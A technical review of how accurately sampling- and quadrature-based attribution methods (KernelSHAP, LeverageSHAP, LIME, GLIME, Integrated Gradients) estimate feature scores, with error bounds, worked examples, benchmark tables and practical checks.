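Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, avoided this difficulty by using the exact A, which does not depend on the model, and estimating only g. The entries of A are the probabilities that a random coalition includes a given feature (always 1/2) or a given pair of features. The scores from this "unbiased KernelSHAP" are a linear function of an average, so they are unbiased, and their variance falls as 1/m by the central limit theorem. The same draws also provide an estimate of that variance.

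The original KernelSHAP estimator needs far fewer samples than the unbiased version. Covert and Lee compared the two on 100 predictions from each of four datasets, and the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same mean squared error. In a separate test on census data, nearly all of the original's error was variance, and its bias was negligible.

The original version can be more accurate, for example on the additive model f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is tenure. With x = (1, 1) and a baseline input of zeros, each feature alone gives v = 1, and the exact scores are (1, 1). Suppose ten draws contain {income} six times and {tenure} four times. The original version fits these values perfectly and returns (1, 1). The unbiased version returns (1.2, 0.8) because it counts the extra draws of {income} as a larger contribution to the model's output.

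Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, which evaluates the complement of every coalition it draws. In the loan example, if {income} is drawn, {tenure} is also evaluated, and the fit is exact. Across the four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples the original needed by a factor of nine on average.

### A finite-sample bound for KernelSHAP

LeverageSHAP, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter presented at ICLR 2025, instead samples coalitions by their leverage. In a regression, the leverage of a data point measures how strongly it can pull the fit toward itself. Here a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(d, s), so every size from 1 to d − 1 is equally likely to be sampled. Known results about leverage sampling give a bound of order d log d evaluations, for an accuracy measured relative to how poorly additive scores fit v.

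Later that year Chen and colleagues, a team at JPMorganChase, published a framework that covers all of these regression methods and gave the original KernelSHAP its first finite-sample bound. Their main step removes the constraint on the total. Any scores with the right total consist of the average score, α = [v(all) − v(∅)]/d, plus deviations that sum to zero. In suitable coordinates, the exact deviations are

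Uᵀy = Σ u_S × y_S, with y_S = √(w(S) × d/(d − 1)) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − λs ].

U is a known matrix with one row u_S per coalition. Its columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so the exact solution contains no inverse or ratio. The number λ can take any value, because subtracting the same amount for every member of a coalition does not change the deviations.

The framework contains two estimators:

- The regression estimator fits the sampled coalitions by least squares. KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP are the versions with λ = α.
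- The matrix-vector estimator samples terms of the sum, divides each by its probability, and averages them. Unbiased KernelSHAP is the version with λ = 0.

Let r be the part of y that remains after the best fit to all coalitions. For KernelSHAP, r_S is the misfit v(S) − v(∅) − Σᵢ∈S φᵢ, multiplied by the same square root as in y_S. Theorem 2.2 states that the Euclidean error is below ε with probability above 1 − δ if the number of evaluations is

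- m = O( γ(r)/(δε²) + η log(d/δ) ) for the regression estimator,
- m = O( γ(y)/(δε²) ) for the matrix-vector estimator.

If p_S is the probability of drawing S, the constants are

γ(z) = Σ (‖u_S‖² / p_S) × z_S² and η = max (‖u_S‖² / p_S).

γ measures the noise, and it is large when coalitions with large entries are rarely drawn. The term with η is the sample size that makes the regression stable, and it depends on neither ε nor the model. The theorem also explains the result for the additive model. There r = 0, so the regression estimator is exact once the sample is large enough for stability. The matrix-vector estimator has to cope with all of y, including the part that additive scores explain. When sampling is without replacement, the theorem still holds, with m as the average number of evaluations.

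### The proof and the 1/δ

The proof starts with the matrix-vector estimator, in which each draw contributes u_S y_S / p_S. This term has mean Uᵀy and mean squared length γ(y), so the average of m draws has an expected squared error of at most γ(y)/m. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the squared error exceeds ε² is at most γ(y)/(mε²), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

For the regression, the exact matrix UᵀU is the identity. A matrix version of Bernstein's inequality shows that the sampled version of UᵀU is within 1/2 of the identity once m reaches the η term. The sampled fit can then at most double the error it receives. That error is a matrix-vector estimate of Uᵀr, whose exact value is zero because r is perpendicular to the columns of U. Applying the first result to r instead of y completes the proof. (The paper at one point describes the matrix that extracts r as the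 projector onto the span of U's columns, but by its definition it projects onto the perpendicular space.)

The derivation gives factors of about 8 for the γ term and 11 for the η term. For KernelSHAP's own sampling, γ(r) is 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)) times the sum, over coalition sizes, of the average squared misfit. If there are 20 features and the typical misfit is 0.1 at every size, γ(r) is about 1.35, and reaching ε = δ = 0.05 takes about 86,000 evaluations for the γ term and 2,500 for the η term.

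The factor 1/δ appears because the bound uses only the variance. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the first term by 100, while the Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling grows by only 70%. A standard remedy is to run the estimator several times independently, each with a failure probability of at most 1/4, and choose an estimate that lies within 2ε of more than half of the estimates. That estimate is within 3ε of the target unless at least half of the runs fail, and with 61 runs the probability of that is below 0.0005.

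### Which coalitions to sample

Chen and colleagues analyse KernelSHAP's sampling, leverage sampling, and a new compromise that takes the geometric mean of the two. In all three, coalitions of the same size are equally likely, so only the distribution over sizes differs. For 20 features:

| Sampling | Probability of size s is proportional to | Size 1 | Size 10 | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel weights | 1/[s(d − s)] | 14.8% | 2.8% | 35.5 |
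| Leverage | the same for all sizes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 19 |
| Geometric mean | 1/√[s(d − s)] | 9.2% | 4.0% | 24.9 |

Kernel weights favor very small and very large coalitions, which helps if additive scores fit v poorly there. Compared with leverage sampling, they reduce γ by a factor of about d/log d in the best case and increase it by a factor of about log d in the worst case. The geometric mean is never worse than leverage sampling by more than a constant factor, and it can be better by a factor of √d.

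The team constructed a model that attains these advantages. Its v is additive except for the smallest and largest coalitions. They leave open whether models in ordinary use behave this way.

### Tests against exact values

Measuring the error requires exact Shapley values, which TreeSHAP computes quickly for tree models. With a single baseline input, a coalition leads to a given leaf if it contains every feature in some set P and none in another set N. A leaf with value c then adds c × (|P| − 1)! |N|! / (|P| + |N|)! to the score of each feature in P, and subtracts c × |P|! (|N| − 1)! / (|P| + |N|)! from that of each feature in N. Summing over leaves and trees gives the exact scores without listing coalitions. TreeSHAP also has a version that fills in absent features from the training counts in the tree, so the version used must have the same value function as the estimator.

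Chen and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on eight tabular datasets with up to 101 features. For each dataset, they explained one prediction, using one baseline input and 100 random seeds. The table gives the median squared error divided by the squared length of the vector of exact scores, so estimating zero for every feature would give an error of 1. Both of their estimators in the table use leverage sampling without replacement.

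| Dataset | Evaluations | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Regression | Matrix-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 10 | 0.022 | 0.000015 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 64 | 0.022 | 0.0015 | 0.079 |
| California | 64 | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.15 |
| Diabetes | 64 | 0.016 | 0.0089 | 0.18 |
| Communities | 50,000 | 0.00081 | 0.00030 | 0.027 |
| Correlated | 50,000 | 0.00062 | 0.000064 | 0.0025 |
| Independent | 50,000 | 0.00048 | 0.00037 | 0.0042 |
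| NHANES | 50,000 | 0.00060 | 0.0022 | 0.0091 |

The regression estimator had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets, and the matrix-vector estimator had the highest on all eight. On the remaining dataset, a health survey called NHANES, the library had a lower error than the regression estimator. The paper prints the same 0.0022 for both quartiles there, which suggests a misprint, but leverage sampling with replacement also had a higher error than the library, at 0.0015. The geometric-mean distribution without replacement had a lower error than the library on NHANES, at 0.00043.

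The image results are less clear. The team again used random forests so that exact values were available, and tested the first ten test images of each dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the regression estimator had a much lower error than the library with 500 evaluations (0.061 against 131). With 100,000 evaluations, the library had the lower error (0.0075 against 0.031), and its ranking of the pixels was much closer to the exact one. The abstract's statement that the new methods did consistently better on images therefore does not hold for MNIST.

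With 100,000 evaluations on CIFAR-10, whose small color photographs have 3,072 inputs each, the regression estimator had an error of 0.43. The library's error was 1.05, which is worse than reporting all zeros. So a sample size that is ample for a table of 100 columns can be useless for pixels. None of these tests used a neural network, and TreeSHAP cannot compute exact Shapley values for one to compare against.

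### Estimators from 2026

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, replaced the 1/δ for unbiased estimators with log(1/δ). They used a concentration inequality that treats the error vector as a whole, which also avoids the extra log d that comes from bounding one feature at a time. If |v| never exceeds C, unbiased KernelSHAP with the geometric-mean distribution needs at most

(4dDC²/ε²) × ln(2/δ) evaluations, where D = ( Σₛ 1/√[s(d − s)] )².

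D is 6.2 for 20 features and approaches π² as d grows. If the outputs are bounded, everything in this formula is known in advance, unlike γ(r). They also show that the geometric-mean distribution minimises this bound.

Adalina reduces the variance further by subtracting a constant from every v(S), which leaves the Shapley values unchanged. The variance depends on the average of v(S)² after this subtraction, which is smallest when the constant is the mean of v. Adalina estimates that mean from the same draws as the scores. Its memory use grows linearly with d, and its bound has the same rate, of order (d/ε²) log(1/δ).

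In tests on tree models from twelve datasets, Adalina did consistently well on related scores that drop the completeness requirement, but unbiased KernelSHAP could be much more accurate for Shapley values. This is probably because unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size instead of a constant. The comparison included only methods with similarly low memory use, so it excluded the regression versions of KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, which had performed best in the earlier tests.

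Li and colleagues also showed that paired sampling always helps an unbiased estimator if v never changes sign, as when the output is a probability, but can hurt otherwise. Pairing amounts to replacing v(S) with half the difference between v(S) and the value of S's complement. *ShapleyOG* (2026) builds an adaptive estimator on "odd" Gaussian processes, whose functions change sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement.

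For the regression version, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error into a simple average and a remainder. If v is bounded and the average has its usual size, the remainder becomes negligible once the number of evaluations m reaches d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP or d log² d for LeverageSHAP, up to constants. Beyond that point the variance should fall as 1/m, a rate Covert and Lee had observed but could not prove.

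The constants matter as much as the rates, so the next table evaluates the bounds for 20 features, outputs between 0 and 1, and ε = δ = 0.05. For the two bounds by Li and colleagues, subtracting 0.5 from v first gives C = 0.5.

| Method | Error the bound covers | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Largest error in any feature | 102,000 |
| Permutation sampling | Euclidean length | 2.0 million |
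| Unbiased KernelSHAP, geometric-mean sampling | Euclidean length | 182,000 |
| Adalina | Euclidean length | 1.9 million |
| All coalitions | No error | 1.05 million |

Adalina's bound is higher than the cost of the exact answer because its proof has larger constants, even though its variance is often lower.

### Estimating the error in practice

KernelSHAP is missing from that table because its user cannot compute γ(r), which depends on the misfit at every coalition, and anyone who knew v for every coalition would already have the exact scores. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the inequality γ(r) ≤ η‖y‖² gives a maximum value to use in place of γ(r), but for the same 20 features this leads to about 16 million evaluations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A user who needs a proven bound should therefore use permutation sampling or the unbiased estimator with bounded outputs, or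 evaluate all the coalitions if there are few enough. Other users have to estimate the error from the samples.

Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule based on the estimated variance. Sampling stops when the largest of the scores' standard deviations falls below a chosen fraction, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, one can also forecast how many samples are needed. If the ratio is 0.05 after 1,000 samples, reaching 0.01 takes about 25,000. For the original KernelSHAP, they obtain the variance by computing separate estimates from small batches and scaling down the spread between them.

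The rule has several weaknesses:

- If one feature scores 0.9 and the rest are near 0, the rule tolerates a standard deviation of 0.009, which is too large to rank features that differ by 0.005.
- If all the scores are equal, the gap between the estimates is itself only noise. It shrinks as fast as the standard deviation, so the rule may never stop.
- Checking the rule after every batch makes it likely to stop when the variance estimate happens to be too low.

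The estimated variance can be zero even when the error is not. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all 20 features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature has a Shapley value of 0.05. In permutation sampling, the last feature added in each permutation gets a contribution of 1, and the others get 0. After ten permutations, at least ten features have never been last, so each of them has an estimated Shapley value of 0 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.

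Variance estimates can also be too high. The bootstrap resamples the evaluated coalitions to see how much the scores vary, and it assumes the coalitions were drawn independently. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when KernelSHAP samples without replacement. Even when the sample contains every coalition and the scores are exact, an ordinary bootstrap still gives a nonzero variance. The paper proposes variance estimates from survey theory, which deals with samples from finite populations.

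Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the error of a run of m₀ evaluations by its difference from a much larger run of m. If the runs are independent and unbiased and the variance falls as 1/m, a run 100 times as large makes the estimated squared error only 1% too high on average. If the larger run includes the smaller run's samples, the estimate is too low instead. For a plain average, doubling the sample in this way gives, on average, only half of the true squared error.

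The comparison also fails if the larger run is no more accurate than the smaller one. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the regression estimator's error rose from 1.5 with 500 evaluations to 10 with 10,000, then fell to 0.43 with 100,000. Anyone who checked the 500-evaluation run against the 10,000-evaluation run would have used the less accurate scores as the reference. A third, larger run can reveal this problem, as can a test on a tree model with the same number of features, for which TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values.

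## Bounding the sampling error of LIME

Like KernelSHAP, LIME fits a regression to randomly altered inputs, so its sampling error can be analysed in much the same way. The main difference is that the user chooses LIME's kernel width. If the kernel is too narrow, almost none of the samples affect the fit.

### The common proof

Let z be a vector that marks which features of an altered input are on, with an extra 1 for the intercept, and let π be that input's weight. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the fit to m samples is

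β̂ = Σ̂⁻¹Γ̂,

where Σ̂ is the average of π × zzᵀ and Γ̂ is the average of π × z × f(x). Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first proof that β̂ converges, for linear models. Later papers on LIME extend it to any bounded model with the same steps:

1. The samples are independent, so Σ̂ and Γ̂ approach their expected values Σ and Γ as m grows. The target is β = Σ⁻¹Γ.
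2. Each entry of Σ̂ is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is off by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2mt²). Adding up these chances covers the whole matrix, and a similar argument covers Γ̂.
3. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If the error in Σ̂ is at most s/2, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is at least s/2, so the norm of Σ̂⁻¹ is at most 2/s.
4. The error in the coefficients is then at most (2/s) × ‖Γ̂ − Γ‖ + (2/s²) × ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ × ‖Γ‖.

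To keep the second term below ε, m has to grow as ‖Γ‖²/(ε²s⁴), so a small s makes the bound very large. The value of s is small when a feature is on in nearly all the samples with significant weight, because the regression can barely separate that feature's score from the intercept.

### What LIME converges to

For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, with equal shares of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. A feature counts as on if its value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the limit for the default weights. Their formula simplifies to

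βⱼ = (weighted average output when feature j is on) − (weighted average output when it is off).

The same rule explains the LIME score of 1/(1 + a) in the loan example f = x₁x₂. The output is 0 when income is off. When income is on, the output is 1 whenever job tenure is also on, which has a weighted probability of 1/(1 + a).

For images, LIME switches each superpixel off with probability 1/2 and fills it with its average color. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that if the kernel is wide, each superpixel's score converges, as the number of samples grows, to the model's average output with that superpixel on minus its average output with it off. Narrower kernels add correction terms. Suppose a model outputs 1 when five particular superpixels are all on, and 0 otherwise. With a wide kernel, each of the five gets a score of about 1/16, so their scores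 add up to about 0.31, even though switching off all five lowers the output from 1 to 0.

For text, LIME picks the number of distinct words to delete uniformly at random, then picks which words. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) give the exact limit of the word scores as the number of samples grows. For a long document and a wide kernel, a word's score is about three times the difference between the average output when that word is present and the mean of these averages over all the words.

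All these limits are linear in f, so the limit for a random forest is the average of the limits for its trees.

When the model is linear, each feature's LIME score is proportional to the model's partial derivative for that feature. The constant of proportionality differs between features, so slopes of equal size can get very unequal scores. In *Explaining the Explainer*, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ scores of about 11.4 and −4.1 for the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and scores close to 0 for eight unused features. For linear models of text, a word's score is approximately its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere.

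For images, the score of a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between its original and replacement values. This equals the sum of those pixels' IG scores when the replacement image is the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far this match extends to neural networks, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. For the top five superpixels, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3. Random lists would give about 0.05.

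### When a relevant feature scores zero

With the default tabular weights, a feature's score in a linear model is its slope times the difference between the average value in the applicant's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the applicant's value is 0.1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the applicant is in the third bin, so the score is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the applicant is in the middle bin, whose average is 0, and the score is 0 for any slope.

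Garreau and von Luxburg consider this undesirable because changing the number of bins can hide a feature that affects the model's output. A score near zero is reasonable here, though, since marginal SHAP gives this applicant only 0.1 times the slope. The four-bin result is harder to defend because an applicant at −0.1 would get −3.33 times the slope, while two applicants at 0.1 and 4.9 would get the same score.

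Changing the kernel width can also reduce a score to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* used a version of LIME that measures distance between feature values instead of comparing bins. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation of 10x₁ − 10x₂, while x₁ kept a nonzero score. With the default weights, the width has no effect on the limit for a linear model, but it can change the sign of a score in other models. In a text example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" has a negative score at a width of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

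*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* also claims that every score's limit goes to zero as the width shrinks. This contradicts its own result for linear models. The zeros in its plots probably come from the ridge penalty, which the experiments include but the theory leaves out.

### The bounds at default settings

These papers write the weight as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), so their width ν equals σ/√2 in the earlier formula for LIME. For outputs between −1 and 1, the number of samples that guarantees a Euclidean error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is, up to a constant, log(8d/δ)/ε² times

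- d⁷p⁸ × exp(2/ν²)/c⁴ᵈ for tabular data with p bins, where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) × exp(−1/(2ν²)),
- d⁹ × exp(10/ν²) for text with d distinct words,
- d⁷ × exp(4/ν²) for images with d superpixels.

For tabular data with ten features, four bins, the default width and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound, including its constant, is about 6 × 10²⁰ samples, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is 6 × 10²⁷ for images and 3 × 10⁶⁹ for text. The theorems therefore prove that LIME converges, but their bounds are too large to be useful for choosing a sample size.

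The effective sample size, (Σπ)²/Σπ², is more informative. It is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would be about as precise as the weighted average. The table gives it for the default settings that Garreau and his coauthors describe.

| Data | Samples | Distance | Width ν | Weight with half the features off | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, 20 features | 5,000 | Euclidean, between on/off patterns | √(0.75d) | 0.72 | 4,980 |
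| Text, long document | 5,000 | Cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3,300 |
| Images, 100 superpixels | 1,000 | Cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 970 |

The text settings date from October 2020 and the tabular ones from April 2022, so users should check them against their installed version. In all three cases, most of the samples contribute to LIME's fit.

### A kernel that is too narrow

Results can differ greatly with another distance. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) studied why image explanations change with the random seed and traced the problem to tiny weights. They use Euclidean distance, so an image with k superpixels off has weight exp(−k/σ²). With σ = 0.25, the weight is exp(−16k), or about 10⁻⁷ with one superpixel off, 10⁻¹⁴ with two and 10⁻⁷⁰ with ten.

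If the image has 20 superpixels, a typical sample has ten of them off. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns keep at least 19 superpixels on, and only these have a weight of 10⁻⁷ or more. They make up about 2 in 100,000 samples, so a run of 16,384 samples contains 0.3 of them on average, and 72% of runs contain none. In those runs, the scores depend on the samples that happen to be closest to the original image, even though all of them are far from it.

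Tan and colleagues explained a ResNet18 network's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds per photograph. At this width, the average Jaccard index between the top 20 superpixels of different runs was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. That may not be far above chance, because two random lists of 20 from 40 superpixels have an index of about 1/3.

They describe 0.25 as LIME's default width, but they chose the Euclidean distance themselves. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the default is cosine distance, which gives an image with half its superpixels off a weight of 0.5, compared with 10⁻⁷⁰ under Euclidean distance. The finding applies to users who combine Euclidean distance with a width of 0.25, and does not show that LIME is this unstable with its default settings.

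### Resampling and the ridge penalty

To remedy this, GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. Its binomial version keeps each superpixel on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and gives every sample a weight of 1. Each pattern is then drawn with probability proportional to its LIME weight, so patterns close to the original image come up more often. This divides both Σ and Γ by the average weight. That factor cancels in Σ⁻¹Γ, so without a penalty the limit is the same as LIME's.

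The bounds differ greatly. Up to constants, LIME needs

d⁹ × 2⁸ᵈ × exp(8/σ²) × log(4d/δ)/ε² samples,

and the binomial version needs

d⁵ × exp(4/σ²) × log(4d/δ)/ε².

The proof in the paper's appendix gives a smaller bound for LIME, with d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ × exp(4/σ²). The two bounds still differ by a factor of 2⁴ᵈ, or about 10²⁴ for 20 superpixels. Since both are upper limits, their ratio does not measure the actual difference in speed.

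Much of the practical difference comes from the ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the fitting error, with λ = 1 by default. If the features are uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each score by S/(S + λ), where S is the weighted sum of the feature's squared deviations from its weighted mean. Both S and the total fitting error grow with the number of samples while λ stays fixed, so the penalty does not change the limit. But when the sample weights are tiny, S takes many more samples to outgrow λ.

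With 20 superpixels, 1,000 samples and a Euclidean kernel with σ = 1, S is about 0.1 on average for LIME, so the scores shrink to roughly 9% of their targets. The effective sample size is only about 21. For the binomial version, S is about 197, and the scores shrink only to 99.5% of their targets. With LIME's default image settings, S is about 125, and the penalty shrinks the scores by less than 1%.

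At σ = 0.25, resampling creates a different problem. The binomial version switches off a given superpixel only once in nine million samples, so a run with 1,024 samples almost certainly contains only copies of the original image. A regression on identical images gives every superpixel the same score. Yet Tan and colleagues report a top-20 Jaccard index of 0.998 for this setting, compared with 0.725 at σ = 1 and 0.661 at σ = 5. The high value may reflect little more than tied scores being sorted the same way in each run. Their experiments at larger values of σ are better evidence for the method, which also needed fewer samples than LIME in those experiments to reach the same stability.

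GLIME also has a version that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching superpixels off. Its scores converge to the same limit as SmoothGrad's, so it is not a faster way to compute LIME scores.

### Checking a LIME run

Running LIME with about ten different seeds shows how much the scores vary. The Jaccard index can summarise how well the top features agree between runs. Two top-five lists have an index of 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four features, and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three. The index ignores the size of the scores, so their standard deviations should be reported too. If the fifth and sixth features have nearly equal scores, they may swap places between runs even when every score is accurate.

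The ridge penalty pulls the scores toward zero in every run, so seeds can agree even when shrinkage is large. Refitting the same samples with a smaller λ tests for this without running the model again. If the scores grow substantially, the penalty was too strong for the sample.

The effective sample size should be well above the number of features. With GLIME's binomial sampling, the effective sample size always equals the number of samples, so one should also count how often each feature was off, since a feature that was never off has no meaningful score.

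LIME also reports a local R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the linear fit reproduces. Tan and colleagues found values near zero for LIME at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, using 2,048 samples. A low R² can mean that the penalty has shrunk the coefficients toward zero, or that the model is far from linear in the region sampled. More samples help only in the first case. In the loan example with a very wide kernel, R² is 2/3 even when the fit uses all four coalitions and the scores are exact. A high R² does not guarantee accurate scores either, because a regression with as many coefficients as effective samples can fit those samples almost perfectly.

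S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang published in 2021, uses hypothesis tests to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. It keeps sampling until the differences that determine the selected features are large compared with their standard errors. As with Covert and Lee's stopping rule for KernelSHAP, users can forecast the required number of samples from a first run. But sampling may never stop if the true scores are equal, so such a test needs an upper limit on the number of samples. Tan and colleagues note that S-LIME's stability requires substantial extra computing time.

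DLIME instead removes the randomness by fitting its linear model to a cluster of training examples near the input. Every run gives the same scores, but Tan and colleagues warn that these may describe the model's local behavior poorly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) classifies many other variants by the part of LIME they change and the problem they address. A variant that changes the sampling distribution or the weights generally changes the target too, so its stability is not evidence that ordinary LIME scores have converged.

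Some of LIME's instability comes from binning rather than sampling. Tabular LIME can give two nearly identical applicants very different attribution scores if they fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may explain some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018. The problem remains wherever LIME uses bins, and adding samples makes both sets of scores more precise without removing the difference between them.

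## Bounding the error of gradient-based attributions

Integrated Gradients (IG) with fixed points on the path has quadrature error, which depends on how fast the gradient changes along the path and on the number and placement of the points. LIME, SmoothGrad and expected gradients draw random samples instead, so they have sampling error.

### Endpoint and midpoint rules

For feature i, let

g(t) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)),

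so the exact IG score is the integral of g from 0 to 1. Divide the path into k steps of width h = 1/k. An endpoint rule treats g as constant over each step, with the value it has at one end:

1. If g changes at a rate of at most M₁, then at a distance s from that end it differs from the rule's value by at most M₁s.
2. Over one step, these differences add up to at most M₁h²/2.
3. Over k steps, the error is at most M₁/(2k).

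The midpoint rule uses the value of g at the center c of each step:

1. Near c, g is a constant plus a linear term plus a remainder. The linear term cancels, because it is positive on one side of c and negative on the other.
2. If the second derivative of g never exceeds M₂ in size, the remainder is at most M₂(t − c)²/2, which adds up to at most M₂h³/24 over the step.
3. Over k steps, the error is at most M₂/(24k²).

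The endpoint bound requires the model's gradient to have a limited rate of change (a Lipschitz gradient). The midpoint bound also requires a limit on how fast that rate changes, so f needs about one more derivative. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) states the endpoint bound as a limit of L‖x − x′‖²/(2k) on the error in the sum of the scores, where L is the gradient's Lipschitz constant and k is the number of steps. With the same L, a baseline twice as far away can therefore need four times as many steps.

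For f(x) = x³, with x = 1 and a baseline input of 0, g(t) = 3t² and the exact score is 1. With ten steps, the right-endpoint rule gives 1.155, an error of 0.155 against a bound of 0.3. The midpoint rule gives 0.9975, an error of 0.0025, which equals its bound. The endpoint rule would need about 600 steps to match that accuracy. The same convergence rates hold for other smooth paths, including those that follow a causal graph.

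### What kinks do to the rates

*Exact Integration of ReLU-type Neural Networks for Solving PDEs* (2026) notes that the gradient of a ReLU network is a step function of the input. The gradient is constant within each linear piece, so either rule is exact there. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses the same property to integrate such networks exactly over regions inside a single piece. All of the error in IG therefore comes from steps that contain a jump in the gradient.

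If V is the sum of the absolute sizes of the jumps in g along the path, the endpoint rule's error is at most V/k and the midpoint rule's is at most V/(2k). Kinks slow the midpoint rule's guaranteed convergence from 1/k² to 1/k but leave the endpoint rule's rate unchanged.

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows this. With x = 3 and a baseline input of 0, the exact score is 1, and the gradient drops from 1 to 0 a third of the way along the path. The midpoint rule gives 0.9 with 10 steps, 1.05 with 20 and 0.975 with 40. Doubling the number of steps halves the error here, whereas for a smooth function it would divide the error by four.

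IG can be computed exactly for some models. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) removes the bias terms from ReLU networks. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along any ray from the origin. IG with a zero baseline is then exactly xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x), which requires only one gradient evaluation. Hesse et al. found that removing the biases had little effect on accuracy.

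Another option is to build the model from polynomials, as *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does for graph networks. The paper uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses the positions and weights of its m points to integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. In the paper's four-block network, g has degree at most 15, so eight points are enough. On five datasets, the network's accuracy was never more than one percentage point below that of a standard graph network. The exactness result applies only to the raw class score, because converting that score to a probability makes it non-polynomial.

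### What the completeness gap measures

The usual check on IG is the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′). Feng and colleagues prove that this gap equals the quadrature error of the summed attributions. Let G(t) be the model's output at point t on the path. By the chain rule, the features' functions g sum to the derivative G′(t), whose integral is f(x) − f(x′). Summing the estimated scores is therefore the same as applying the quadrature rule to G′. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable model, but the argument also works for a ReLU network unless the path runs along a kink.

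The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from the baseline does not reflect errors that cancel across features. For f = x₁³ − x₂³ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the exact scores are 1 and −1. The right-endpoint rule gives 1.155 and −1.155 with ten steps, and 3 and −3 with one step, but the gap is 0 in both cases. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) acknowledge that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error.

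A trained network can have a small completeness gap even when the IG scores within it are inaccurate. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (November 2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, split IG scores among the chains of neurons that connect input to output. They examined the chains through one neuron of a digit classifier on 1,012 images of the digit 3. With eight steps, the network's overall completeness gap was below 1% of the change in output, but on 179 of the images, every chain through that neuron got a contribution of exactly zero. With 16 steps, this happened on only 38 images.

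The gap can also be tiny when the baseline input is wrong. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explained a language-model classifier's uncertainty about its answer, scored from 0 to 1. In one test, adding a decisive clue to a medical question lowered the uncertainty by 0.48. Using the question without the clue as the baseline input required aligning its tokens with those of the longer version. The alignment changed the model's output for the baseline so much that the difference became an increase of 0.003. IG accounted for that increase with a gap of about 0.00001, but the increase was not the effect of the clue. Comparing the model's outputs for the baseline input before and after such preparation reveals the problem.

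### Doubling the steps

A better check on individual scores is to double the number of steps, k, and compare the results feature by feature. The remaining error is about equal to the change in a score if the error falls as 1/k, and about a third of the change if it falls as 1/k². For x³, doubling from 10 to 20 steps moves the endpoint estimate from 1.155 to 1.076, a change of 0.079, and the remaining error is 0.076. For f = x₁³ − x₂³, the two scores change by this amount in opposite directions, so the check detects the error that the completeness gap misses.

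With an endpoint rule, doubling the number of steps reuses all the old points, because the new points are the midpoints of the old steps. Twice the new estimate minus the old one is exactly the midpoint estimate for the original number of steps. For x³, this gives 0.9975 without any more gradient evaluations.

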